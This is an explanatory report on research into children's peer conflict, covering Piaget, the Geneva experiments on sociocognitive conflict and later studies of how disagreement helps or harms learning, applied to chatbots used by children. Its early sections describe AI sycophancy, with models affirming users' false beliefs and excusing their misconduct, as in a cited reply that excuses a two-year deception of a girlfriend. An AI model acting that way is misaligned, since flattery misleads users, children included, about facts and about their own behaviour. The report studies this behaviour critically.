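# What research on children's peer conflict implies for AI that disagrees

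## What do psychologists mean by peer conflict, and what is an always-agreeable AI?

Peer conflict is open disagreement or opposition between children of roughly equal standing, such as classmates, friends or team-mates. Developmental psychologists have written about it since at least the 1930s. Many treat it as a problem, but some also think that arguing with an equal helps a child learn to reason and to get along with other people. This second idea is now relevant to AI chatbots, which many children use and which tend to agree with their users. Several researchers worry that people who get used to so much agreement will stop learning from those who object.

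### Disagreement, with or without a fight

Psychologists use "conflict" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech, where it suggests shouting or worse. Laursen and Hafen (2009), in *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships*, define it as disagreement shown in opposing behaviour or incompatible views. Conflict may involve anger, aggression, competition or dominance, but it doesn't require any of them. Two seven-year-olds who calmly disagree about whether a whale is a fish are in conflict. A child can also be aggressive without any prior disagreement, for example by shoving a stranger in the lunch queue on a whim.

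This definition is so broad that conflict is hard to count. Laursen and Hafen point out that people report more conflict on questionnaires about "disagreeing" than on ones about quarrelling, fighting or arguing. People also report more disagreements on a checklist of possible topics than in a daily diary, and the two people involved often differ on whether they disagreed at all. If one study links conflict to good outcomes and another links it to bad ones, the first thing to check is whether they counted the same events.

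The psychologists Laursen and Hafen compare a conflict to the plot of a play. A conflict has a topic, an opening objection, moves and countermoves, a resolution and an aftermath. Conflicts about the same topic can go very differently after the opening objection. Laursen and Hafen describe three common patterns, taken from a 2001 study of adolescents' conflicts with parents and friends.

In a constructive conflict, the mood stays neutral or friendly, and the two sides look for a solution together and negotiate a result both can accept. Suppose two girls are building a den with one blanket. One wants it for the roof and the other for the floor. They argue, try it on the roof, and agree to put their coats on the floor.

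A coercive conflict involves anger and pressure, and it ends when one side overpowers the other, usually with a lopsided result. For example, a boy insists that his friend's goal did not count. He shouts, then threatens to take his ball home, and the friend gives up the goal to keep the game going.

Unresolved conflicts vary in mood and tactics, but in all of them somebody disengages before anything is settled. For example, two friends argue about which of them broke a borrowed game controller, the bell rings, and neither brings it up again.

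Many real quarrels will be mixtures, since a shouting match can still end in a fair deal. Researchers also developed this scheme by studying adolescents, so it may not fit five-year-olds as well. Laursen and Hafen acknowledge that they can say little with certainty about how the effects of conflict change with age.

Researchers often study siblings alongside friends, but siblings are a borderline case of peers because an older sibling usually has more power than a younger one. Friendships, unlike family ties, are voluntary and can end over a quarrel, so a child who wants to keep a friend has a reason to handle a disagreement well.

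### Piaget's claim about equals

The best-known argument for the value of peer conflict comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). He traced developmental change to moments when disagreement upsets a child's existing way of thinking. Disagreement with other children had a special place in his account because, as Laursen and Hafen explain it, peers have equal power. A parent can end an argument about bedtime by ruling on it, but peers have to explain their positions, defend them and negotiate. Each child also hears an alternative, which may lead them to reconsider their own view and occasionally find that it was wrong.

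On this account, the benefit comes from the kind of talk that children have to use with each other because they are equals. The other child does not need to know more, and a peer is generally a worse source of information than an adult.

The claim somewhat idealises the playground. Children of the same age differ in size, popularity and nerve, and the coercive pattern consists of disputes that one child wins by power. Piaget's reasoning applies to the extent that two children are equals in the matter they are disputing.

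Other psychologists think disagreements have a social benefit as well as an intellectual one, by giving children practice at saying what they want and at working with someone who wants something else. The social benefit needs its own evidence, because a child could become better at reasoning about whales without becoming any better at sharing a blanket.

Many studies report an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. Researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 small and one of about 0.5 medium.

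### Companions and sycophancy

In this report, an AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company, emotional support or personal conversation, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. The definition depends on use because a product's label is a poor guide to how people use it. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article from the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age, gives an invented but believable example. A pupil opens a chatbot for help with a maths problem, finishes the exercise, and then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The pupil is now using the same software as a companion.

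Sycophancy is an AI's habit of affirming a user's views or actions when that is not warranted. A chatbot that agrees with a child who is right is not being sycophantic. A friendly tone is also distinct from sycophancy, although the experiments in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* link the two.

Researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean two different things. The older and narrower meaning is agreement with false statements of fact. The same paper on warm models defines sycophancy as output that affirms a user's stated belief regardless of whether it is correct. To test for it, the researchers ask a model the same question twice, once on its own and once with a wrong answer attached, such as "I think the answer is X". If the model gets the plain question right and then switches to the user's wrong answer, the user's belief caused the error. Questions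 that the model gets wrong both times cancel out, so errors from ordinary ignorance are not counted as sycophancy.

The other meaning is approval of the user's conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, meaning general affirmation of the user's actions, perspective and self-image. They argue that tests that use false factual claims such as "Nice is the capital of France" will miss it. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's literal statement but excuses the user's conduct.

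Stanford University (2026) published an example from the same research. A user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model's reply attributed the deception to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Approval of conduct is harder to measure because there is no objective record of who was in the wrong, so Cheng and colleagues used human judgement as the standard. Part of their material was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were at fault. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases. That is a lot of misplaced approval, but the models did not approve every time, so the term "always-agreeable AI" simplifies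 what real systems do. The tested models, which included GPT-4o, have since had successors.

Both meanings are relevant to children's conflicts, but they apply to different kinds of question. Piaget's argument about reasoning concerns questions that often have a right answer, where the worry would be an AI that accepts false claims. Most children's quarrels are about the other kind of question, such as whose turn it was, who started it, or whether a joke was mean. A chatbot that answers factual questions correctly could still tell each child in a quarrel, in separate conversations, that they had behaved well.

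### How many children use chatbots, and for what

The most recent British figures are in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published by the communications regulator Ofcom on 24 November. The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, and 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily. Children of the Digital Age gives the same 81% for internet users aged 8 to 17, so it is unclear whether the figure includes children aged 8 to 10.

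Using chatbots for company is much less common. Among chatbot users aged 8 to 17, 9% had used one for company or to have someone to talk to, while 53% had used one for schoolwork. Even if 81% of all online children in that age range use chatbots, that 9% is about 7% of online children. The share is lower if the 81% figure applies only to older children.

That could be an undercount. A child who asks a chatbot for advice about a friend may not think of it as "company", according to Children of the Digital Age, and the answers do seem to depend on what the survey asks. In May, Ofcom (2026) reported that 11% of all children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Cheng and colleagues cite a US survey in which nearly a third of teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of people for "serious conversations". None of these numbers measures how often children bring quarrels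 to a chatbot, which is what we would most like to know.

Children also start using AI early. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a nationally representative American survey of 1,211 young people. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of the nine-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13.

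### From the worry to an argument

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, described this worry in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a two-page commentary that *Science* printed alongside the study by Cheng and colleagues. "Social friction" here means the discomfort of hearing that other people see things differently. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry says, "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." People use feedback from others to work out how to fit into their social world. A flatterer's feedback is distorted, and Perry argues that someone who gets it knows less and less about how to deal with the real social world. Myra Cheng, the study's lead author, told Stanford University, "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people."

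Perry was responding to experiments on adults, whose average age was 38 and who became, among other things, less willing to apologise after talking to a sycophantic model. The worry could be greater or smaller for children. They have had less practice with other people, so they may have more to lose. But they also spend most weekdays at school, where other children will contradict them, and this may make the worry smaller.

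Applied to children, the worry about agreeable AI leads to an argument about how developers should build chatbots, and every step of it is open to doubt. The argument is that conflict with equals teaches children things they need, that agreeable AI removes conflict, and that AI should therefore disagree with children.

The claim that conflict teaches children may be too broad. Even in Laursen and Hafen's account of Piaget's view, children benefit from the challenging, constructive dialogue within a conflict, and opposition alone does nothing. The studies they found that link conflict to benefits all describe constructive conflict, and the effects of how often children disagree are more complicated than "more is better". An AI designed around the broad claim could therefore supply opposition without the constructive dialogue.

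Researchers have done little to test directly whether agreeable AI removes conflict for children. The argument about the blanket still happens even if a chatbot agrees with the child. The child loses something only if the chatbot takes up time that would otherwise go to friends, or changes what the child does about a quarrel. *Children of the Digital Age* describes a possible example of the second, in which a child repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends and comes to rely on it instead of talking to them. It adds that researchers have yet to establish how common this is or what follows from it.

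The conclusion that AI should disagree assumes that disagreement from a machine affects a child the same way as disagreement from another child. Piaget's reasoning gives some grounds for doubting this, because it depended on the two parties being equals who had to reach an agreement. A chatbot has no stake in who gets the blanket, and the child can end the dispute by closing the app. A chatbot is also not much like an equal in knowledge. The ethicist Cody Turner told Scientific American that users tend to see a computer as more objective than a person. A child who sees a chatbot that way might treat its objection like a teacher's ruling and give in. The conclusion also leaves out milder remedies. A developer could train a model to stop approving of bad conduct without training it to argue, or could have it suggest that the child talk to the friend.

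## Does disagreeing with a peer improve children's reasoning?

The most direct tests of whether conflict teaches children are studies of reasoning. Starting in the 1970s, a group in Geneva gave young children problems that they reliably got wrong, had someone disagree with them, and later checked whether they could solve the problems alone. Many could, and some improved even when the person disagreeing with them was also wrong. Later findings are less encouraging. In one careful American experiment, children's thinking got worse after a discussion about as often as it got better.

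### How a disagreement could change a child's mind

The Geneva group called the process sociocognitive conflict, meaning that a person's thinking is upset when a partner sees the same thing differently. It is easiest to see in a conservation task, one of Piaget's tests of whether a child understands that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. Grossen and Perret-Clermont (1982) describe a version with juice in *Elementos para uma psicologia social do desenvolvimento operatório da criança*. A child pours juice into two identical glasses, then empties one of them into a taller, narrower glass. The experimenter asks whether there is still the same amount in both. Children usually understand that there is at about six or seven. Before that, they tend to say that one glass now has more.

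Suppose two six-year-olds are going to drink the juice, Nina from the tall glass and Karl from the wide one. Nina sees that the level in her glass is higher and says she has more. Looking longer would only confirm her answer, because her level would still be higher.

Karl has noticed instead that his glass is wider, so he says that he has more. His disagreement gives Nina a reason to doubt herself that the glasses alone did not. He is looking at the same juice, he is as sure as she is, and his glass really is wider. She can't ignore him, because they can't start drinking until they agree that the shares are fair. Karl has the same problem, because the juice in Nina's glass is higher.

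The children can resolve their disagreement by seeing that each of them noticed something true but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The juice stands higher in the tall glass because the glass is thinner, and the amounts are still equal because nobody added or spilled any. Neither child knew this at the start, so neither could have taught it to the other.

Mugny, Levy and Doise (1981), in *Conflito sócio-cognitivo e desenvolvimento cognitivo*, describe how a partner's disagreement can help a child reason. An objection rouses the child, which may make them look harder for a solution. It also shows them that another answer exists, and it can draw their attention to something they had overlooked, such as the width of the glass, even if the partner's own conclusion is wrong. The child has to stay involved, though, because a partner who takes over the task leaves them nothing to work out.

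Perret-Clermont (2022), in *Socio-cognitive conflict*, stresses the importance of being puzzled and thinks the child can find the answer after the conversation. But the child has to notice the disagreement. According to Grossen and Perret-Clermont, four-year-olds rarely gained anything from discussing a similar task about numbers, apparently because children need some development before they can see that two views differ. They also report that six- and seven-year-olds reasoned better about the juice when one glass was their own and the other was the experimenter's than when the glasses belonged to two dolls.

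### The Geneva experiments

*Social interaction and the development of cognitive operations* (Doise, Mugny and Perret-Clermont, 1975) reported the two founding experiments. In the first, pairs of children managed a spatial task that children of the same age could not do alone. A pair can succeed because one child does all the work, so this result is weak evidence of what either child understood. In the second, more informative experiment, children who did not yet understand the conservation of liquids worked on a task that required them to coordinate with others, and afterwards they had acquired the reasoning that conservation requires.

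Perret-Clermont describes the four-step design the group used to find out whether individual children had changed. Each child takes a test alone. Some children then work with a partner for only 8 to 15 minutes, while a control group does not. Everyone takes the test alone again, generally after a week, and once more after a month. A child who had only repeated a partner's words, or had agreed to avoid an argument, should return to their earlier reasoning by then. Perret-Clermont also used the later tests to check whether the new understanding carried over to other tasks, and found that it did.

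Much of this research used a model village instead of juice. The experimenter arranges toy houses on a card marked with a lake or swimming pool. The child has to build the same village on a second card, which faces a different way, so that a man climbing out of the water would find every house in the same place. The child may not walk around the cards. Beginners turn the whole village to fit the new card but overlook the changed position of the water. More advanced children get either left and right or front and back correct, but not both.

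Mugny and Doise, in *Factores sociologicos y psicosociologicos del desarrollo cognitivo*, used the village to test whether a child needs another person or only needs to see the problem from two sides. They tested 133 children aged about five to eight at two schools in and around Barcelona. The main comparison covered the 72 who could not already solve the task. Some worked in pairs of equal ability and had to agree on one copy. The partners sat on opposite sides of the village, so the same mistake led them to different answers. The other children worked alone, building a copy from one side and then going round to the other side to check it.

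A week later, 23 of the 33 children who had worked in pairs (70%) had improved, compared with 18 of the 39 who had worked alone (46%). The difference is fairly large, but the evidence for it is shaky. Mugny and Doise report p < .04, which holds only for a one-sided test. An ordinary two-sided test of the same statistic gives about .08. They also counted the two members of each pair as independent, although the children had influenced each other during the session. They could not test the children again later, so we don't know how long the improvement lasted.

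Perret-Clermont writes that in some of the Geneva studies, children from disadvantaged families started behind but caught up completely after the discussion. In the Barcelona experiment, such children only narrowed the gap. At the end, 36 of the 63 children at the school in a working-class district solved the problems fully, compared with 52 of the 70 at the better-off school.

The researchers also gave disagreement a good chance of helping. They chose children who did not know each other, so that nobody came with a reputation for being clever. They avoided pairing children whose abilities were far apart, kept the mood closer to play than to schoolwork, and gave each pair a decision to make together. Perret-Clermont stresses that putting children around a task and waiting for them to progress is not enough. An argument between classmates over homework will lack several of these conditions,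 so these experiments are better evidence that disagreement can improve children's reasoning than that it usually does.

### Learning from a partner who is also wrong

The children may have been copying. If the partner knows the answer, a child can pick it up without any conflict, much as they would from a teacher. Mugny and colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments and found that children nearly always progressed when they encountered a correct answer, whether they discussed it with someone or only watched someone give it.

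The first evidence that copying does not fully explain children's improvement came from two early Geneva studies. Children who half understood a task improved after working with children who did not understand it at all, so they could not have copied the understanding from their partners. Perret-Clermont calls this the most striking result of the first studies, but Mugny and colleagues point out that children who half understand a task tend to improve with any practice, so the partner may have added little.

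In their own experiment, they selected 72 children, aged between five years and six years eight months, who had all failed the village task completely. A control group repeated the task alone. For each of the other children, an adult experimenter built a rival village next to the child's. The adult's village was correct for one group and half right for another. For a third group, it was worse than the child's own but still followed a consistent rule, and for the last group it had no pattern.

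The adult argued the same way whatever the village looked like. The adult placed each house, commented on it, and asked whether the child agreed. If the child preferred their own village, the adult defended the other one. If the child switched sides, the adult began to express doubts, such as "I could be wrong too". The adult never explained the principle, and the child couldn't end the discussion by giving in.

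| What the adult built | Children who had improved straight afterwards | Children who had improved about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (child worked alone) | 3 of 14 | 3 of 11 |
| A correct village | 12 of 14 | 11 of 13 |
| A half-right village | 8 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| A village worse than the child's | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| A village with no pattern | 2 of 15 | 2 of 11 |

Ten of the 15 children who argued with an adult whose village was worse than theirs improved, although copying the adult would have made them worse. Several of them went on to build a fully correct village, which nobody had shown them. Only one of the children who saw the half-right village did. Mugny and colleagues suspect that these children accepted the adult's answer and stopped looking for a better one.

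Children who were contradicted by an opponent who had built a patternless village did no better than children who worked alone, so contradiction alone did not help. It seems that a rival answer helps only if it makes enough sense for the child to see what it is based on. This counts against trying to help children simply by opposing them more often.

After two weeks, only the children who had seen a correct village were still clearly ahead of those who had worked alone. The difference between 8 of 15 and 3 of 11 could easily be due to chance, and several children had missed the second test. In a follow-up with slightly younger children, the researchers used only the worse village and gave some children a second session. At the last of three tests, 10 of the 14 children with two sessions were ahead of where they had started, compared with 6 of the 13 with one. A single short disagreement may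 not produce lasting change if nobody supplies the right answer.

The partner who disagreed with the child in this experiment was an adult, whereas Piaget emphasized equals. But the adult took unusual care to keep the child from deferring, so the result leaves open whether the partner has to be an equal.

Other researchers have set two equally mistaken answers against each other, as in the example of Nina and Karl. When two rods of the same length lie side by side and one is pushed along, each sticks out at one end. A young child may look at one end and say that the rod sticking out there is longer. In an experiment that Mugny and Doise describe, an adult told children who gave this answer that the other rod was longer, because it stuck out at the other end. The children made considerable progress even though the adult was using their own faulty rule.

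Ames and Murray's *When two wrongs make a right* (1982) is the best-known replication of the Geneva finding that equally incompetent children can help each other. Perret-Clermont calls it meticulous. *Conservation through conflict* (1991), by a student at the University of British Columbia, tested the idea without a live partner. In that study, 136 children aged five to eight did conservation tasks, some presented as stories. In half of the stories, two characters gave conflicting wrong answers. The student concluded that mere exposure to such a conflict can affect children's reasoning, but called the claim that two wrong answers are enough "controversial".

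Several studies found no benefit when neither child understood the task. Mugny and Doise's 1978 work in Geneva suggests one reason. Children in their experiments built a model village, and two children who made the same mistake from the same seat would build the same wrong village and have nothing to argue about. Pairs like this made no progress, but pairs of equal ability did when the children sat on opposite sides. The pairs who agreed are the closest that these early experiments come to a child with an agreeable chatbot. Agreeing did not make the children worse at the task, but they missed a chance to improve.

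### What 71 studies of peer interaction add

All of these experiments are small, and many come from the same few researchers. A 2020 meta-analysis by Tenenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 71 studies, with 7,103 participants aged 4 to 18. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Alone, in pairs, or in groups* (2023), a review for teachers from the Technical University of Munich, the meta-analysis found that children who worked with peers learned more on average than children in the comparison groups (*g* = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.54). About 65% of the children who worked with peers did better than the average child in the comparison groups.

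Children who worked with peers did better than children who worked alone, by 0.45. They did worse than children who worked with an adult, by 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.70 worse to 0.10 better. Because that interval includes zero, Clearing House Unterricht concludes that working with a peer and working with an adult are equally effective. But only ten studies made this comparison, and their results could also mean that adults are much better partners. Piaget's account suggests that children should learn more from equals than from adults, and these studies don't show that.

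The average effect was 0.61 in the 39 studies where researchers told the children to reach agreement and 0.17 in the 33 where they did not. The theory of sociocognitive conflict predicts this difference, because children who have to agree can't ignore each other's objections.

However, this difference comes from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. For example, conservation tasks showed the largest effect of any subject, at 0.98, and researchers in Piaget's tradition typically tell the children to agree. Some of the instruction's advantage could therefore come from the task. The task probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, because only nine studies used conservation tasks. Even if all nine were among the 39, the remaining 30 would still have a simple average effect of about 0.5.

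A bigger problem with using the meta-analysis as evidence about conflict is that it measures peer interaction without separating pairs who disagreed from pairs who didn't. Children who work together may argue, but they may also explain things, catch each other's mistakes, divide the work or copy.

One of the trials that Clearing House Unterricht discusses shows how hard it is to separate the effect of talking with a peer from the effect of extra practice. In 2007, Schwarz and Linchevski gave 60 Israeli tenth graders a test of reasoning about the weights of blocks. Thirty-two of them then worked in pairs on three of the test's nine problems and explained their solutions to each other. The other 28 did no more problems until the second test, three weeks after the first. The pairs improved and the others didn't, but the trial cannot show whether the talking or the extra practice helped.

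The meta-analysis also contains little evidence on moral questions, which are what children mostly quarrel over. Only three of the studies concerned moral reasoning, and their average effect was 0.31, with an interval from -0.14 to 0.67, so there may be no effect at all. The 24 studies of scientific reasoning give a firmer estimate of 0.45. The average effect was higher for participants aged 11 to 18 (0.62) than for younger children (0.33), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

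### When the wrong answer wins

Early researchers saw little sign that children talk each other into worse ideas, though presumably they can. Mugny and colleagues found few cases in the literature where a child who understood a task lost that understanding after working with a partner who did not.

The psychologist Jonathan Tudge suspected that conservation tasks had made peer disagreement look more helpful than it is. In *Processes and consequences of peer collaboration* (1992), he explains that a child who understands conservation feels that the amount of juice *must* stay the same, while a child who doesn't is usually less certain. So in the typical experiment, the child who was right was also more confident, and either correctness or confidence could have won the argument.

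Tudge therefore used a different problem, in which a child who understands more can be less sure. Children looked at a balance beam with weights on each side and predicted whether it would tip. Some children only count the weights and ignore how far they are from the middle, so they never have to guess. More advanced children also consider distance, but only if the weights are equal. The most advanced children in the study knew that distance always matters but not how to combine it with weight, so they had to guess on the harder problems.

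Tudge began with 162 children aged five to nine at a school in Ithaca, New York, and dropped nine who did not understand the task at all. Some of the rest worked alone, and others with a partner whose rule was the same, better or worse. When partners made different predictions, Tudge asked them to explain their reasons to each other and agree on an answer, and then moved out of earshot. Wooden blocks held the beam still throughout, so the children never found out who was right. Tudge tested each child individually a few days later and again after about a month.

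Tudge could classify 54 of the pairs. In 23 of them, at least one child improved and neither got worse, while in 21, at least one got worse and neither improved. The other ten pairs stayed the same. When partners had started with different rules, the weaker partners gained an average of about two-thirds of a step on his scale of rules, and the stronger partners lost about as much. Both changes were still there a month later.

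Both the gains and the losses came mostly from children adopting their partner's reasoning. Stronger children who did so fell by 1.33 steps on average, while those who didn't hardly changed. Weaker children who adopted better reasoning rose by 1.10 steps, compared with 0.22 for other weaker children.

The only pairs that succeeded reliably were six in which the stronger child's rule gave a definite answer to every problem and the weaker child had to guess on some. All six weaker children improved, and none of the stronger children declined. These pairs are the most like those in the conservation experiments. The other pairs with different rules were as likely to decline as to improve. They included 12 in which the stronger child had to guess on some problems and the weaker child did not, and in five of those the stronger child declined.

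This could happen when one child senses that a weight further out should count for more but can't say by how much. The other child says that the side with four weights goes down because four is more than three. The second child is wrong, but the argument is clear, gives an answer every time, and is hard to rebut with a hunch.

Confidence can't explain all of the declines, though. In another 12 pairs, both children had rules that never required guessing, and the stronger child declined in seven of them, the worst result of any unequal pairing. Tudge also inferred confidence from the type of rule and did not ask the children how sure they were. None of the pairs had a way to check which answer was right. Tudge thinks his own silence may have made this worse, since children expect an adult to correct a wrong answer and may have taken silence as approval. In another study of similar problems,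 he gave children feedback and saw no sign of decline.

Some of the decline may also be a statistical artefact, because the children with the most advanced rule had little room to rise and much more room to fall. Of the eight who worked alone, four declined, compared with three of the eight who had a weaker partner. When Tudge left out the children with the highest and lowest rules, the stronger partners still declined, but the decline was no longer statistically significant after a month, when that group had only nine children. The exact balance of gains and losses is therefore uncertain, but the much larger losses among stronger children who accepted worse reasoning would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

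A domineering partner can be a problem even when they are right. In the 1978 village study, beginners made no progress with partners who had mastered the task. Mugny and colleagues think the experts, who were very sure of themselves, took charge and left the beginners with nothing to do. Similar children in the later experiment learned the same answer from an adult who kept questioning both villages, so the answer was not too advanced for them. In their review, *Conflits et apprentissage. Régulation des conflits sociocognitifs et apprentissage*, Buchs, Darnon and colleagues likewise conclude that conflict can help learning, have no effect on it or harm it, and they attribute much of the difference to whether people examine the question, try to win or give in.

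## What makes a disagreement help or harm learning?

An objection can make people doubt their answer, or doubt that they are as able as the person who disagrees. A group of social psychologists in France and Switzerland argue that the effect of a disagreement depends on which doubt is stronger. People who worry mainly about the answer look at the question again, while those who worry mainly about their ability try to protect their sense of competence by arguing back or giving in, and tend to learn less.

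### Two doubts and three responses

In *Le conflit*, Sommet, Darnon and Butera give the example of two first-year psychology students, Cédric and Stéphane, who are trying to work out what causes bipolar disorder. Cédric thinks the cause is genetic, and Stéphane thinks it is the patient's social surroundings. Cédric could go back to his course notes, try to show that his opinion is better than Stéphane's, or tell Stéphane that he is right.

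"Conflict regulation" is the researchers' term for how people handle a disagreement. If Cédric goes back to his notes, his regulation is epistemic, because he is examining the question. If he tries to beat Stéphane, it is competitive. If he gives in, it is protective, because nobody can make him look less able once he has agreed.

Researchers usually ask people afterwards how they responded to the disagreement. In *Dealing with a disagreeing partner* (Darnon, Doll and Butera, 2007), the epistemic items include thinking about the text again and looking for "a solution that could integrate both points of view". In *To Confirm or to Conform?* (Sommet, Darnon and Butera, 2015), the competitive items include resisting and trying to show that the partner was wrong. The protective items include going along with the partner's opinion and thinking that the partner's answer was more correct.

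Someone who gives in to a correct partner can end up with the right answer but not the reasons for it. This complicates the finding that children gain more when researchers tell them to reach agreement, because giving in is the quickest way to agree. Some of the children in Tudge's balance-beam experiment who dropped a better rule for a worse one may have given in, though Tudge did not measure this.

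### One objection, worded two ways

If doubt about ability is what harms learning, people should learn less from an objection that criticises them than from one that sticks to the subject. Darnon and colleagues tested this on 34 French psychology undergraduates. Each student discussed a text about social categories by computer with what they believed was another student, but the replies were prepared in advance. The text had four parts, each with a question, and the student received a reply after answering each one. Three of the four replies expressed disagreement and one expressed agreement. Half of the students received objections about the text, while the other half received objections that made much the same points but also questioned their competence.

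The real messages in the experiment differed more than later descriptions suggest. Those descriptions contrast "I wonder whether the answer should be" with "I think you are wrong". In one of the mild messages used in the experiment, the partner wrote, "I thought 'randomly assigned' and 'not classified' were identical." The harsh version made the same claim but opened with "No, you didn't get it."

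Students in the two groups replied about equally often, but in the mild group an average of 30% of a student's replies expressed doubt about their own answer, compared with 4% in the harsh group. The mild group also gave reasons more often (75% of replies against 47%), although the evidence for this difference is weaker. The harsh group felt there had been more disagreement, even though both groups received three objections.

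The students then took a three-question test on the disputed parts of the text. The mild group averaged 2.15 out of 3 and the harsh group 1.49. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a fairly large effect if it were real. But with only 17 students in each group, chance would produce a gap this large in nearly one experiment in ten.

The experiment also had no group whose partner agreed, so we can't tell whether the mild objections helped, the harsh ones did harm, or both. In an experiment the same laboratory published in 2002, students who met disparaging objections learned less than students who met no disagreement, which suggests that harsh objections do harm.

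Another difficulty is that the harsh messages were both ruder and more certain, since "I thought" is tentative as well as polite. A partner who was courteous and completely sure might have had either effect. Certainty may not put everyone off. Darnon and colleagues cite research in which fourth-year students were influenced more than first-years by a negotiating tone and less by an authoritarian one. Beginners may expect someone who knows the answer to state it.

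The questionnaires only partly supported the theory. On average, the two groups did not differ reliably in how much they said they had examined the question or tried to win. The replies are better evidence because they record what the students did at the time, and they suggest that the harsh messages made students less willing to reconsider.

### Learning and proving oneself

People can also bring a worry about their ability into a discussion, however politely the other person speaks. Darnon, Butera and Harackiewicz (2007) studied this in *Achievement Goals in Social Interactions*, again with an imaginary partner. They gave 78 French psychology undergraduates a text about eyewitness testimony. They told some students, "you are here to learn", told others that they were there to get a good grade and prove their abilities, and gave the rest no such instruction. The partner then disagreed with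 half of the students on three of four questions and agreed with the other half on all four.

The partner's objections were polite and plausible, but wrong. For example, according to the text, witnesses remember a crime less well if they saw a weapon. After the students correctly gave this answer, the disagreeing partner replied that a weapon would make a witness more attentive. The students took a difficult 12-question test straight afterwards and again one or two weeks later. The table gives the average of the two scores, out of 12.

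| What the researchers told students to do | Partner disagreed | Partner agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | 7.93 | 6.59 |
| Prove their ability | 5.66 | 7.15 |
| No such instruction | 5.70 | 7.11 |

When the partner disagreed, students told they were there to learn did clearly better than both other groups, but the instructions made no reliable difference when the partner agreed.

The benefit of disagreement for the first group is less certain. They scored 1.34 points higher with a disagreeing partner than with an agreeing one, but this difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p < .09), as do the losses in the other two groups. The experiment is good evidence that a person's goal matters when someone disagrees with them, but weaker evidence that disagreement beats agreement, even for people who want to learn.

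The groups did not differ on the researchers' measures of effort. Whatever instructions students had, disagreement made them less sure of themselves and led them to return to the text more often, an average of 1.7 times compared with 0.3. Darnon and colleagues suggest that the groups reread it for different purposes. A student who wants to learn may be checking whether they understood, while one who wants to look good may be looking for proof that they were right. The researchers didn't measure these purposes directly. But *Mastery and Performance Goals Predict Epistemic and Relational Conflict Regulation*, by Darnon, Muller and colleagues, reports two other studies in which people who wanted to learn tended to try to integrate both points of view, while people who wanted to perform well were more inclined to defend their own competence.

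Misinformation may also explain part of the result. The partner's objections were false, so any student who accepted them would have started the test with a false belief. Because the agreeing partner confirmed correct answers, the experiment can't show what happens when a partner agrees with a mistake, which is the case that matters most for sycophancy.

Students who got no special instruction did about as badly with a disagreeing partner as students who were asked to prove their ability, which may be the most worrying result. Darnon and colleagues think this is because university students compare themselves with one another by default. If they are right, students in that setting may need some help to learn from an objection. Children may compare themselves less when they play than when they are in class, but this experiment did not test that.

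### A partner who knows more

A better-informed partner has more to teach but is also more of a threat. *To Confirm or to Conform?*, by Sommet and colleagues, reports four studies of how people respond when such a partner disagrees with them. The studies compared the goal of doing better than other people with the goal of not doing worse. The previous experiment had concentrated on the first goal.

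In the first study, 139 Swiss university students read a text about how people remember lists, then received a message contradicting it, supposedly from either another undergraduate or a doctoral student. When the sender was a doctoral student, participants who cared more about outdoing others reported more resistance, and those who cared more about not falling behind reported giving in more. When the sender was an undergraduate, neither goal predicted the response. So a more competent partner strengthened whichever defensive tendency a person already had.

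The participants in the second study were the closest in age to children. The researchers assigned each of 70 pupils at a French vocational school, most of them probably between 16 and 18, one of the two goals and showed them a contradicting opinion from a pupil in the same year or a higher one. The pupils then rated two graphs, one matching their own answer and one matching the other pupil's. When the other pupil was in a higher year, those trying to excel favoured their own answer more strongly than those trying not to fall behind.

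In the third study, students who knew nothing about their partner's ability responded more like students with a superior partner than like those with an equal one. This suggests that not knowing whether someone is cleverer may be enough to make people feel threatened. Children who argue with a chatbot may be in a similar position, since they have few ways to judge its knowledge.

In the last study, researchers gave students made-up test scores, then had them discuss the causes of Alzheimer's disease face to face in pairs. Observers watched videos of the discussions and counted remarks that supported or attacked a position without giving a reason. The result was clear for giving in but borderline for fighting back.

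The effects in these studies were small to medium, and Sommet and colleagues did not test what anyone learned. *Learning and Instruction* (2015), an encyclopedia article, cites other experiments in which students learned from an expert who disagreed with them, but complied superficially if the expert made them feel incompetent. This fits the Geneva experiment with the model villages, where children learned a good deal from an adult who contradicted them but kept admitting doubts.

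### What is known about children

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a French-speaking university student. The tasks were short, most of the partners were imaginary, and much of the evidence on how people handled disagreement is self-reported. Some people may not notice that they gave in, and others may prefer to say that they thought hard. A nine-year-old arguing with her best friend also has much more to lose than a student typing to a stranger.

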